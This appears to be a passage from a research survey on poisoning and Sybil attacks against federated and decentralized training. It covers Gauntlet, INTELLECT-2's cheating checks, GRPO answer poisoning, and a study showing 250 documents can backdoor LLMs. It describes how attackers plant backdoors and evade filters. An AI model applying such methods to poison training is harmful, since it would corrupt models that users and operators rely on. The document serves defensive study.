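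FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on handwritten digits under hidden attacks and a cruder attack that sends random numbers, while an earlier method, Basil, reached 29.4% to 38.1%. Much of this gap was due to noise in the simulated connections, which made Basil fail under the cruder attack even though it rejected every malicious model.

The 20 honest rounds are also a weak test of FedSharp, which evaluates each model without any record of who behaved well before. Waiting would help an attacker more against a defence that builds up trust, as it did against the peer-sampling protocol that counts how often it has received each address. An attacker who changes many parameters is a more serious threat to FedSharp. Its threshold for digits implies a model of about 90,000 parameters. If we ignore channel noise, an attacker could pass the first filter by spreading the change evenly over about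 630 of them, and would then have to pass only the test on the node's own data.

### An alarm instead of a guaranteed model

All these systems try to keep training while attackers are present. Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, in *VALID*, drop that requirement. Their protocol makes two promises, both with high probability:

- If there are no attackers, all nodes reach the best joint model, as fast as they would with ordinary training.
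- If there are attackers, each honest node either ends with an acceptable model or raises an alarm.

Ordinary robustness requires an acceptable model in every case, but this gives honest participants worse models even when nobody attacks, as Krum's results in the BALANCE evaluation showed. Bakshi and colleagues argue that attackers are absent most of the time, so a method should have no drawbacks when there is no attack.

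A model is acceptable if it could have come from honest participants whose data differ by no more than an agreed limit. In the earlier example, one participant's data favour 0 and a malicious participant claims that its data favour 10. With the loss (x − c)²/2, where c is the favoured value, the best joint answer is 5. The two gradients there are 5 and −5, so the average of their squares is 25. The honest participant accepts 5 if the agreed limit is at least 25, and otherwise raises an alarm. Bakshi and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do better, because an attacker can always invent data and otherwise behave honestly.

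Nodes check each other after training. They exchange short hashes of everything they sent and received, which lets them detect whether a neighbour sent different values to different nodes or departed from the update formula. They then test whether the final gradients are within the agreed limit.

Because the protocol may raise an alarm instead of delivering a model, it doesn't need an honest majority, as long as the honest nodes remain connected to one another once the attackers are removed. The one-half limit doesn't apply here because it covers methods that must always deliver a model. The proof requires bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have, and a limit on heterogeneity that everyone knows in advance.

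The alarm shows that someone cheated, but not necessarily who. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the nodes could then switch to a robust method or try to remove the attackers from the network. If the nodes just start again, the same attacker can trigger another alarm at the end of the next run, and no node gets a model.

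## When anyone can join: counting identities, computing power or stake

Bans and limits on the malicious fraction work only if one attacker can't have many identities. Suppose 100 honest participants use a rule that withstands any malicious minority. If accounts are free, one attacker can open 100 of them and control half the network. This is called a Sybil attack, after the title of a 2002 paper by John Douceur.

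A permissionless system, which anyone can join without vetting, therefore has to count something scarcer than names. The usual candidates are computing power, stake (money that a participant puts at risk) and a record of past work. If honest participants hold a total of H, an attacker who wants a share f has to bring

f/(1 − f) × H

If honest participants hold H units of the resource being counted, an attacker must add a quarter of H to control a fifth of the total, half of H to control a third, and H to control half.

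An attacker can rent computing power for just as long as the attack lasts, so a network's protection depends on how much computing power its honest participants have. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives rough figures. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). The chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 came to about 350, so one company could have had almost 300 times the computing power of all those volunteers. Networks that pay their participants can grow much larger. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what Meta's chips would use. But Long points out that payment also gives participants a reason to fake the work and collect the reward.

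Stake differs because the attacker can sell it afterwards. Unless the system confiscates it, the attack costs only the fall in its price. Buying from honest holders also reduces the honest stake, H. If honest holders have staked 100 tokens, an attacker needs 50 new tokens to reach a third of the total stake, but only about 33 if it buys them from those holders.

A good record takes time and honest work to build. It can still be for sale if accounts change hands.

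### Admission by work done

The random checks and bans of Gorbunov and colleagues start from a fixed list of peers. To let strangers join during training, they add a trial period:

1. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else and publishes a signed hash of each one. The other peers leave these gradients out of the average.
2. Randomly chosen validators repeat some of the computations.
3. After T approvals, the newcomer becomes trusted. Its gradients now count, and it can serve as a validator.
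4. A single missing or false entry leads to a ban, even after the trial.
5. The number of newcomers on trial can be at most half the number of trusted peers. The rest wait in a queue.

With n trusted peers, k validators per step and a malicious fraction δ, collecting T approvals from honest validators takes on average

T × n / (k × (1 − δ))

steps. For 100 peers, 5 validators, 20% attackers and T = 10, this comes to 250 steps of unused work.

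The trial makes it pointless to split one processor between several identities. If an attacker runs two identities on one processor and computes honestly for a randomly chosen one in each step, each identity has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of passing ten checks. The attacker can then expect 0.002 trusted identities on average, whereas it would have one if it used the whole processor for a single identity. Both identities pass about once in a million attempts. The attacker's share of trusted identities is therefore close to its share of computing power.

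Attackers' share of identities can be slightly higher than their share of computing power, because malicious validators can approve one another without repeating any work and use the saved time to run more identities. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore require the attackers' share of computing power to stay a little below one half.

Bans also become temporary, because a banned attacker can rejoin. The proof that training can reach any desired accuracy therefore no longer applies, since it relied on each attacker taking a finite number of bad steps. The trial still slows the attacker down. In the example, a trusted peer that attacks in every step lasts 25 steps on average before an honest validator catches it, and its next trial takes 250 steps. An attacker could instead behave well until all its identities are trusted and then attack with them together.

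Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making the trial long enough for the model to recover between attacks. A trial lasting a tenth of the run would have been over three times as long as the longest recovery in their main experiments. But those experiments used a fixed list of peers. So did a larger one, in which the protocol banned 31 attackers among 64 machines within 150 steps. No newcomers joined, so the admission rule, which they call a heuristic, remains untested.

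### Looking for copies

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, propose SybilWall, an early defence for peer networks meant to recognise Sybil identities by their similarity. They assume that one attacker's identities share the same poisoned data and so send similar models. Each node adds up the models that each neighbour has sent over time and gives less weight to neighbours whose totals are nearly parallel. Nodes also pass on signed totals from elsewhere in the network, so a node with only one Sybil neighbour can compare it with the attacker's other identities.

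The SybilWall experiments used 99 honest nodes and four image collections. On handwritten digits, attacks succeeded less often when the number of Sybil connections per honest node was higher, across a range from 0.1 to 2. Extra identities thus worked against the attacker. But SybilWall does not stop a lone attacker, which has no copies that could expose it. Backdoors also kept getting stronger during training, though more slowly than under many other rules.

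The method assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each identity. An attacker who has enough will send models that differ, so here too each identity requires about one participant's worth of computing power. Attackers may be able to use less by adding random noise to parameters that hardly affect the model's answers, a possibility Werthenbach and Pouwelse mention themselves.

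### Paying with good behaviour

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, give every participant a reputation r between 0 and 1. After each round, at least three other nodes test on public data whether the participant's update improved the model, and the majority decides the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two running totals then change:

α ← 0.95α + o

β ← 0.95β + (1 − o)

r = α/(α + β)

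Both totals start at 1, so a newcomer has a reputation of 0.5. A participant's reputation determines how much its updates count in the average, how likely it is to be selected, and how much its vote counts when the network decides whether to accept a new model. New identities must also wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the averaging or take part in the most important votes.

Under this formula, an attacker does not need to behave well for long before starting to do harm. A newcomer whose first five updates all help reaches a reputation of 0.87, about the level of established honest nodes. After a long perfect record, k harmful rounds in a row reduce a node's reputation to 0.95ᵏ, even if the evaluators catch every one. After 13 such rounds, it is still above a newcomer's 0.5. Jia and colleagues call this strategy "reputation farming" and leave its analysis to later work.

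Their Sybil test used attackers without any record. It added 300 new identities to 1,000 honest nodes and measured how often the network correctly accepted or rejected a proposed model:

| Basis for voting | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Reputation | 84.2% |
| One vote per solved puzzle | 62.8% |
| Fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

The puzzle was a weak baseline because it took only five seconds of processor time per identity, so one processor could have solved the puzzles for all 300 in 25 minutes. The 84.2% is also hard to attribute to the Sybil identities. Their reputations were 0.5, compared with at least 0.85 for honest nodes, so they held at most 15% of the voting weight, and a decision needed 67%. The network would have made no mistakes if every honest node had voted correctly, so some honest nodes presumably misjudged models or failed to vote.

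In a separate test with 20% malicious nodes, the system reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.4% for BALANCE. These figures are mostly from single runs, and Jia and colleagues don't treat the gap as significant.

### How Gauntlet selected updates for Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger open system. Strangers trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word-pieces). Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. In every round, peers trained for 20 minutes and uploaded a compressed update to the model. A validator chose up to 20 of these updates, and all peers downloaded and averaged the same ones. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens.

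The selection method, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes that run, in which the validator worked as follows.

The validator runs quick checks on whether an update arrived on time, whether it is in the right format, and whether the peer is more than about three steps out of sync. For the last check, it compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own.

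**The loss test.** For a random handful of peers, the validator measures the loss L on some text D before and after applying the peer's update Δ on its own:

score(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the current parameters and β for a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful update usually gets a negative score.

A peer could pass the loss test by copying someone else's update, or by registering several times and uploading the same update each time. Each peer therefore has to train on its own assigned text. The validator runs the loss test on that text and on random text, and records +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less. The running average of these marks becomes positive for a peer that trained on its assigned text and stays near zero for a copier. Each failed quick check cuts the average by a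 quarter.

Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, but the order of the peers is more stable. So the validator treats each round as a match between the tested peers and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system made for multiplayer games. A peer's final score is its rating multiplied by the running average from the previous test, so a peer that copies another's update scores close to zero, however good that update is.

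The system averages the updates from the highest-scoring peers. In the smaller run, it averaged updates from 15 peers, each scaled to the same length. Covenant-72B scales updates using their median length, so a peer can't dominate the average by sending an enormous update.

These tests tie influence to computing power, since every identity has to do its own training. Payments in the smaller run also discouraged splitting computing power among several identities, because they grew with the square of the score. If scores were proportional to computing power, one peer with a score of 10 would earn ten times as much as ten peers with a score of 1 combined. But a saboteur wants influence rather than payment, and all selected peers have equal weight, so ten peers that are just good enough to be selected have ten times the influence of one excellent peer.

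### What an attacker would have needed

According to the appendix of the Covenant-72B report, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them had their updates included in the aggregate. With equal weights and scaled lengths, one peer's maximum weight was therefore about 1/16.9, or 5.9%, in a round of average size, and 5% when all 20 places were full. It would have been higher in rounds with fewer contributors.

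In a round with 17 contributors, four malicious peers would have held more than a fifth of the weight, and nine a majority. At eight processors per peer, an attacker would have needed 32 processors for the first and 72 for the second. This is expensive for an individual but not for a company or a state. The attacker would also have had to keep all its peers among those selected.

Even a minority could have done harm, because the loss test might not have removed a malicious update. A peer could train properly on its assigned text and also add a backdoor, and its update would still lower the loss on ordinary text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the Gauntlet paper that some malicious behaviour may escape detection and that a peer can do damage before its score falls. In the smaller run, 15 peers contributed per round but the validator tested only five, so at least ten contributors did not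 face the loss test each round.

The Covenant-72B report contains good evidence that open participation can produce a useful model. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on about twice as much text. The report's account of the method, training and participation doesn't include accuracy with a known fraction of malicious participants, an attack success rate, or the number of bad updates Gauntlet caught and honest ones it rejected. The benchmark results can't replace these measurements, because nobody knows whether anyone seriously attacked the run, and a backdoor would leave the scores almost unchanged.

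The simulations in the Gauntlet paper don't show how well its ratings withstand deception, because none of the simulated peers tried to deceive the validator. They compared an ordinary peer with one that trained on twice as much text and one that had fallen three steps behind, and the ratings distinguished all three.

The number of participants is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different peer IDs and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change owners. But one owner can hold several IDs, so fewer than 70 people or organisations may have taken part.

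### Misbehaviour in open runs

The Covenant-72B team used Gauntlet to filter out poor or bad-faith submissions, including suspected copies, but its participation figures don't show why each submission was excluded. In a round with 24 submissions and 17 contributors, the limit of 20 contributors explains four of the seven exclusions. The other three peers must have failed some test, which could mean cheating, a technical fault or a poor update. The Gauntlet paper reports that scaling updates to equal length "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in practice, but doesn't give the number of such peers or describe what they did.

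More is known about the kinds of cheating that designers expect. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a 32-billion-parameter model that learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the answers that earn rewards. Anyone could contribute a machine to write answers. The designers guarded against several shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Check |
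| --- | --- |
| Running a cheaper or altered model | The worker commits to the model's internal values, and a validator recomputes them |
| Letting a small model write and the large one only process the text | The validator looks at how likely the large model finds the chosen tokens |
| Stopping early | An answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10% |
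| Choosing easy problems | A formula picks the problems from the worker's address, the step and its number of submissions |
| Inventing rewards | Reported values must lie within fixed limits |

Most of these shortcuts suit a participant who wants to do less work or earn a larger reward. The check on problem choice is weaker against Sybil identities, because someone with many addresses could work out each address's problems in advance and submit answers only to the easy ones.

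Jaghouar and colleagues ran the training, the validator and the servers that distributed the model on trusted machines, so outside workers never sent gradients. This removes the most direct way to attack the parameters, but malicious workers could still try to poison the text the model learns from.

### The power of validators and operators

The people who manage an open run can also harm it. In Gauntlet, the validator decides whose updates count, and peers that average a different set fall out of sync and lose their scores. Bittensor allows several validators, but in the smaller run the one with the most stake supplied the list of selected peers. A malicious validator in that position could have chosen only malicious peers, even if there were few of them.

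Taking over that position may require far less than half the stake. If ten validators held 10 tokens each, a newcomer with 11 would have the largest stake, with about 10% of the total. Lidin and colleagues describe the arrangement as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

In April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B report, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people manage the approval of network upgrades, and Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controls the group. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's part of the network, taking away the company's control over its community channels and selling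 tokens to put pressure on it.

Steeves replied the next day that he has no power to suspend those payments and denied forcing Covenant out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The two men had co-authored the Gauntlet paper a year earlier. Their public statements don't settle who is right, and neither accused the other of tampering with a model. But if one person could cut off payments, that person could drive honest peers away and raise the malicious fraction without adding any attackers.

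The dispute also lowered the price of stake. Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement, so an attacker could have bought the same number of tokens for about a sixth less.

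## How tested attackers differ from real ones

Attacking an open run requires processors or tokens, while attacking a phone system requires phones, and many experiments assume the attacker has an enormous number of them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading attacks assume up to 25% malicious clients and leading defences up to 50%. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

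### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker realistic. One falsifies the data on a device and can reach at most 0.1% of clients. The other breaks into the device's software and edits its updates, which is harder, so it can reach at most 0.01%. For Gboard, these limits come to a million phones and 100,000 phones. They rest on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not on counts of compromised devices. (Two of the four authors work at Google, so they know such systems from the inside but also have an interest in their reputation.)

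The main argument for such low limits is that controlling many phones is expensive. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or exploit a security hole in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. With that much access, stealing passwords or committing bank fraud would probably pay better. Someone inside the company that makes the app could reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably control the server too, and most research excludes attackers who control the server.

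At $25 each, the 250 million phones needed to make up the usual 25% of Gboard's users would cost over $6 billion, which makes that share implausible. The 100,000 phones needed for 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. The same percentages cost less in a smaller app because they require fewer phones. For an app with 100,000 users, 0.01% is ten phones, or $250, and 25% is 25,000 phones, or $625,000.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits using untargeted attacks on simulated systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, 25 to 50 of which took part in each round. The table gives the accuracies for plain averaging from their introduction.

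| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(For handwritten characters, their results section gives different losses: about 5 points from data poisoning and about 2 from model poisoning.)

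The paper concludes that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. But it also calls a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant, because the fall would help a competitor and the operator might never notice it. By that standard, all three losses from model poisoning in the table are significant.

Plain averaging did as well as it did because malicious clients seldom took part. When 0.01% of clients are malicious, a random sample of 50 contains one in only 0.5% of rounds. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that phone systems may draw up to 5,000 clients per round. A sample of that size contains a malicious client in 39% of rounds. They also scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that reaches 82% before an attacker wrecks it still scores 82%. This measure is fair only if the server notices the damage and returns to an earlier copy of the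 model.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set limit, kept the loss of accuracy to at most one percentage point at realistic fractions of malicious clients, as did Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. It also did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On the photographs, accuracy was 86.6% with or without norm-bounding, but 46.9% with Krum. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients editing their updates, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm-bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

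### Why the estimate does not apply to small or open networks

One malicious peer in a network of 20 is already 5% of participants, or 500 times the 0.01% limit. Experiments with 4 attackers among 20 peers may look extreme by the standards of a phone system, but such an attack requires control of only four machines.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that hospitals or banks training a model together sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, so an attacker would have to break into a large organisation and stay there unnoticed, or persuade a member to risk prosecution. They also report that data poisoning had no effect on such groups, even with plain averaging. The argument about contracts is plausible for a fixed list of known institutions.

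Shejwalkar and colleagues don't cover open runs, where an attacker can join with its own machines instead of breaking into someone else's. They also assume that the operator already blocks fake identities, and argue that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. A permissionless network has no operator who could do this.

### Backdoors with few attackers and irregular participation

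Chen and colleagues applied similar reasoning to backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues had left out of their experiments. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server drew 10 clients at random in each round. Attackers could not see honest clients' updates or scale up their own, and the server used plain averaging without any defence. Clients differed in their data, computing speed and connection reliability in the "practical" setting, but not in the "ideal" one.

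Chen and colleagues ran six published backdoor attacks on six datasets. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost everywhere. In the practical setting, success depended on both the attack and the data:

- On hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase, which targets unusual inputs, remained effective at every malicious fraction. Three others did much worse: DBA, which splits the trigger among attackers, Neurotoxin, which changes parameters that honest updates rarely touch, and model replacement.
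- On shopping records, model replacement largely failed. This may be because the attack depends on scaling up the malicious update, which the practical threat model rules out.
- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Attack success also fluctuated strongly between rounds on four of the six datasets, and a larger malicious fraction did not always produce a stronger backdoor. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the settings to random selection, small numbers of attackers and heterogeneity. But their definition of the two settings mentions only heterogeneity, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed. Random variation between runs could also explain some of the irregular results, especially at 1%, where only one client is malicious.

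They conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk of poisoning. The evidence supports this well for backdoors, although the results on photographs and text show that the threat remains under realistic conditions. The conclusion is not well supported for untargeted attacks, because the paper leaves out those results. Researchers also disagree about what is realistic. The smallest share of malicious participants that Chen and colleagues tested, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for attackers who edit updates.

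Chen and colleagues used no defence because real systems seem to have few. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, 11 had no defence against poisoning. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and the simulator Flower, all offer Krum. Some platforms only run simulations, but six of the eight meant for real use also had no defence. The survey covers what the software offers, and operators may add their own protections. Still, experiments that combine a strong attacker with a strong defence may differ from practice in both respects, and testing a defence that real systems lack makes those systems look safer than they are.

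### Attackers that never communicate

Most strong attacks require malicious clients to share information and agree on what to send. Coordinating thousands of phones takes a lot of resources, and a firewall may detect the traffic. *XFED* removes this requirement. Each infected device first trains normally, then shifts its update in a harmful direction. It sets the size of the shift from the changes in the joint model over earlier rounds, so it needs no contact with other attackers and no knowledge of the server's defence.

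The table gives results for handwritten digits with 20% malicious clients. SignGuard, FLAME and FreqFed are newer defences that try to filter out suspicious updates. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update on a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to client updates that point in a different direction.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to XFED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain averaging) | 95.0% | 81.4 |
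| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 |
| FreqFed | 94.3% | 80.9 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 |

The three newer filters protected the model no better than plain averaging, and failed even when only 5% of clients were malicious. Coordination still helped attackers against the median and the trimmed mean. The Stat-Opt attack, whose participants share their updates and know the server's rule, caused losses of 14.3 and 21.3 points respectively.

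*XFED* disputes the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems, but most of its experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious. That is 2,000 times the limit of 0.01%, and in its phone-scale simulation of 50,000 clients it means 10,000 infected devices. Independent attackers are easier to run, but someone still has to infect the phones, avoid detection and keep the malware working as the app changes. Both papers' results could be right, since they tested such different fractions.

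The attack also needs to observe how the joint model changes from one round to the next. In a phone system, only the selected clients receive the latest model. If the server draws 1% of clients per round, as in the phone-scale simulation, a given phone would receive the model about once in 100 rounds, so an attack on a real system would have to work with much less information.

*XFED* recommends FLTrust where the server can collect trusted data. FLTrust's accuracy depends heavily on how well those data represent the task. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when one class was heavily over-represented in the trusted data.

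FLTrust is also vulnerable to attackers who falsify nothing. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) describe clients that train only on their own correctly labelled examples but keep choosing the ones on which the model does worst, which makes the joint model forget what it has learned. With at most 10% of clients compromised, the attack lowered the accuracy of a system protected by FLTrust by about 9%. Experiments that simulate data poisoning only by swapping labels can therefore underestimate the damage an attacker can do without access to the update itself.

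### Poisoned answers instead of poisoned updates

The defences so far mostly compare lists of numbers. In reinforcement learning, participants may instead exchange text. Each node has its copy of the model write answers to problems, the nodes share the answers, and every node trains on all of them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows that an attacker can teach honest participants' models unwanted behaviour through these answers alone.

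They studied a common method called GRPO, in which the model learns from groups of answers to the same problem. A simple program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Each answer i then receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

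The attack works because training gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a malicious node contributes 3 of 12 answers, all correct but with unwanted text added, and the other nine are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73, and training reinforces the unwanted text along with the correct solution. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the advantage of the poisoned ones drops to 0.58. The attack is therefore strongest on problems that the honest models can't yet solve.

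Blagoev and colleagues used four copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them malicious. They used the malicious copy to try to teach the honest ones four kinds of behaviour, and tested two defences. The first accepts an answer only if every token is among the 50 most likely at that point according to the node's own model. The second uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters to judge whether the answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content.

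| Behaviour | Result without a defence | Did the token check stop it? | Did the judge stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a fixed phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations | Yes | Yes |
| Loading an outside code library | Over 50% of answers | Yes | Yes |
| Getting one simple sum wrong | About 90% of relevant answers | No | Only after about 50 iterations |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | No | No |

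The defences look less effective in the detailed results than in the abstract, which reports that they prevented every attack except the long answers. The token check failed against the wrong sum because an incorrect digit can still be among the 50 most likely tokens. The judge did not stop honest models from learning the error at first, but they later unlearned it.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions that Blagoev and colleagues took from the dataset, but it accepted only 1.5% of the answers with the wrong sum and 3.8% of those with the added phrase. Without writing out its reasoning, it accepted 86% of the answers with the phrase. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of them even with reasoning, often because it didn't treat the phrase as irrelevant. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, for example by including text meant to influence its verdict,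 so a real attacker might do better.

The protocol also affects how many attackers an attack needs. When all nodes answer the same problems, an attack fails if the malicious share is very small. But when each node chooses its own problems, a malicious node writes every answer in some of the groups, and reducing the malicious share made little difference in the test with the wrong sum. The percentage of attackers needed under one arrangement therefore can't be applied to the other.

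These experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. A quarter of the nodes were malicious, and the models were small. Most of the attacks took longer to work on a model with 3 billion parameters. The attackers also had the correct results, although two of the attacks worked just as well when the attackers guessed by taking the most common result among several attempts. In a deployed system, another node can also regenerate an answer and reject any that differs, if all nodes run the same model with a known random seed and exactly reproducible calculations. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test this, and they knew of no active decentralised system of this kind that paid its participants.

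### Why a percentage can hide the danger

Experiments usually report the malicious fraction that a system tolerates. For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They included some documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

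With 100 poisoned documents the backdoor failed, but with 250 it worked in models of every size. The attack was no weaker in the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes for this part of the study. They trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text as well as the usual amount, and ran each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

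A percentage limit on poisoned text that was correct for a small test model would be far too high for a large one. Suppose a designer considers training safe if less than 0.001% of the text is poisoned. For the smallest model, that limit allows about 70 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest, it allows about 1,500, six times as many as the attack needs.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for backdoors that did something other than produce gibberish. One switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant, made the model comply with harmful requests. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to teach the model a different response. By contrast, every honest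 example helps to maintain overall accuracy.

All these models were trained centrally, so there were no participants' updates to average or filter. If the result carried over to joint training, very few attackers would be enough. Suppose a million participants supplied equal shares of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which would fit into two participants' shares. Two participants are 0.0002% of the total, or one five-hundredth of the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning.

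But two participants would probably not be enough. In the same study, when Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate steps. A phone that takes part once can influence only one round. Further clean training also weakened the German backdoor, though slowly. A peer in an open language-model run could attack more easily, since it may contribute to every round and process billions of tokens. It could spread a few hundred poisoned documents so thinly that its updates looked almost normal. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with joint training to find out how many documents such an attack needs.

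### When the plain mean beats robust rules

The choice of attacker can reverse the ranking of defences. In an earlier example, five hospitals sent honest updates of −3, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.2. Suppose a sixth hospital has swapped labels in its data but follows the training procedure, and sends −1. The mean of all six updates is 0, which is off from the honest mean by 0.2, while the median is 0.95, which is off by 0.75. If the sixth hospital instead writes its own update and sends −100, the median is still off by 0.75, but the mean is −16.5, which is off by 16.7.

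Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove a similar result for peer networks. Their attackers have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol, which limits how far their gradients can stray. In the plain method, each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' models, and the weights that each node gives and the weights that it receives both add up to 1. When honest participants' data differ so much that a poisoned gradient is no more unusual than an honest one, the squared error that remains after long training is of order

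δ² × ξ² for the weighted mean

δₘₐₓ² × ξ² for the best robust rules of the kind they analyse

Here ξ measures heterogeneity, δ is the malicious fraction of the whole network, and δₘₐₓ is the largest malicious fraction in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself. The weighted mean spreads each participant's influence evenly over the network, so the attackers' location does not matter. A robust rule, however, has to work with whatever mix of honest and malicious nodes a single neighbourhood contains.

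With one attacker among ten nodes, δ is 0.1. If an honest node has only the attacker and one honest node as neighbours, δₘₐₓ is one third, and the formulas suggest an error about eleven times larger for the robust rule, ignoring constant factors. In sparse networks, the guarantee for robust rules can also disappear, while the one for the weighted mean remains.

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten nodes, one of which had reversed labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. When each node held different classes, the weighted mean was among the best methods on a well-connected network and clearly better than most robust rules on two sparse ones. This advantage disappeared when the nodes held similar data. On the well-connected network, all methods then did well, while with moderately different data two robust rules, FABA and IOS, were the most accurate. The result therefore applies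 when the nodes' data differ extremely and the attacker is fairly weak.

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect ten times as many clients with falsified data as clients with edited updates. A designer who tests only against edited updates might therefore choose a rule that discards unusual honest participants to stop an attack that seldom happens. But a single participant who edits its update can ruin a plain mean. Norm-bounding may be a good compromise, since it limits the size of updates without discarding unusual ones, but the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues support it only against untargeted attacks by a small fraction of participants.

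### What is known about real attacks

The arguments about realism contain little evidence from real attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues reason from costs and expert opinion, and Chen and colleagues from simulations. *XFED* describes a hypothetical attack in which malware infects phones that train a system such as Gboard. It cites as precedents Triada, which takes control of Android phones, Joker, which steals data through malicious apps, and Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems. These show that malware can spread widely or be aimed at specific targets, but none attacked joint training.

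Operators of open training runs have come closest to documenting real misbehaviour, but they don't say whether anyone meant to damage the model or only to collect a reward for little work. None of these accounts shows that an outsider deliberately poisoned a deployed model through joint training.

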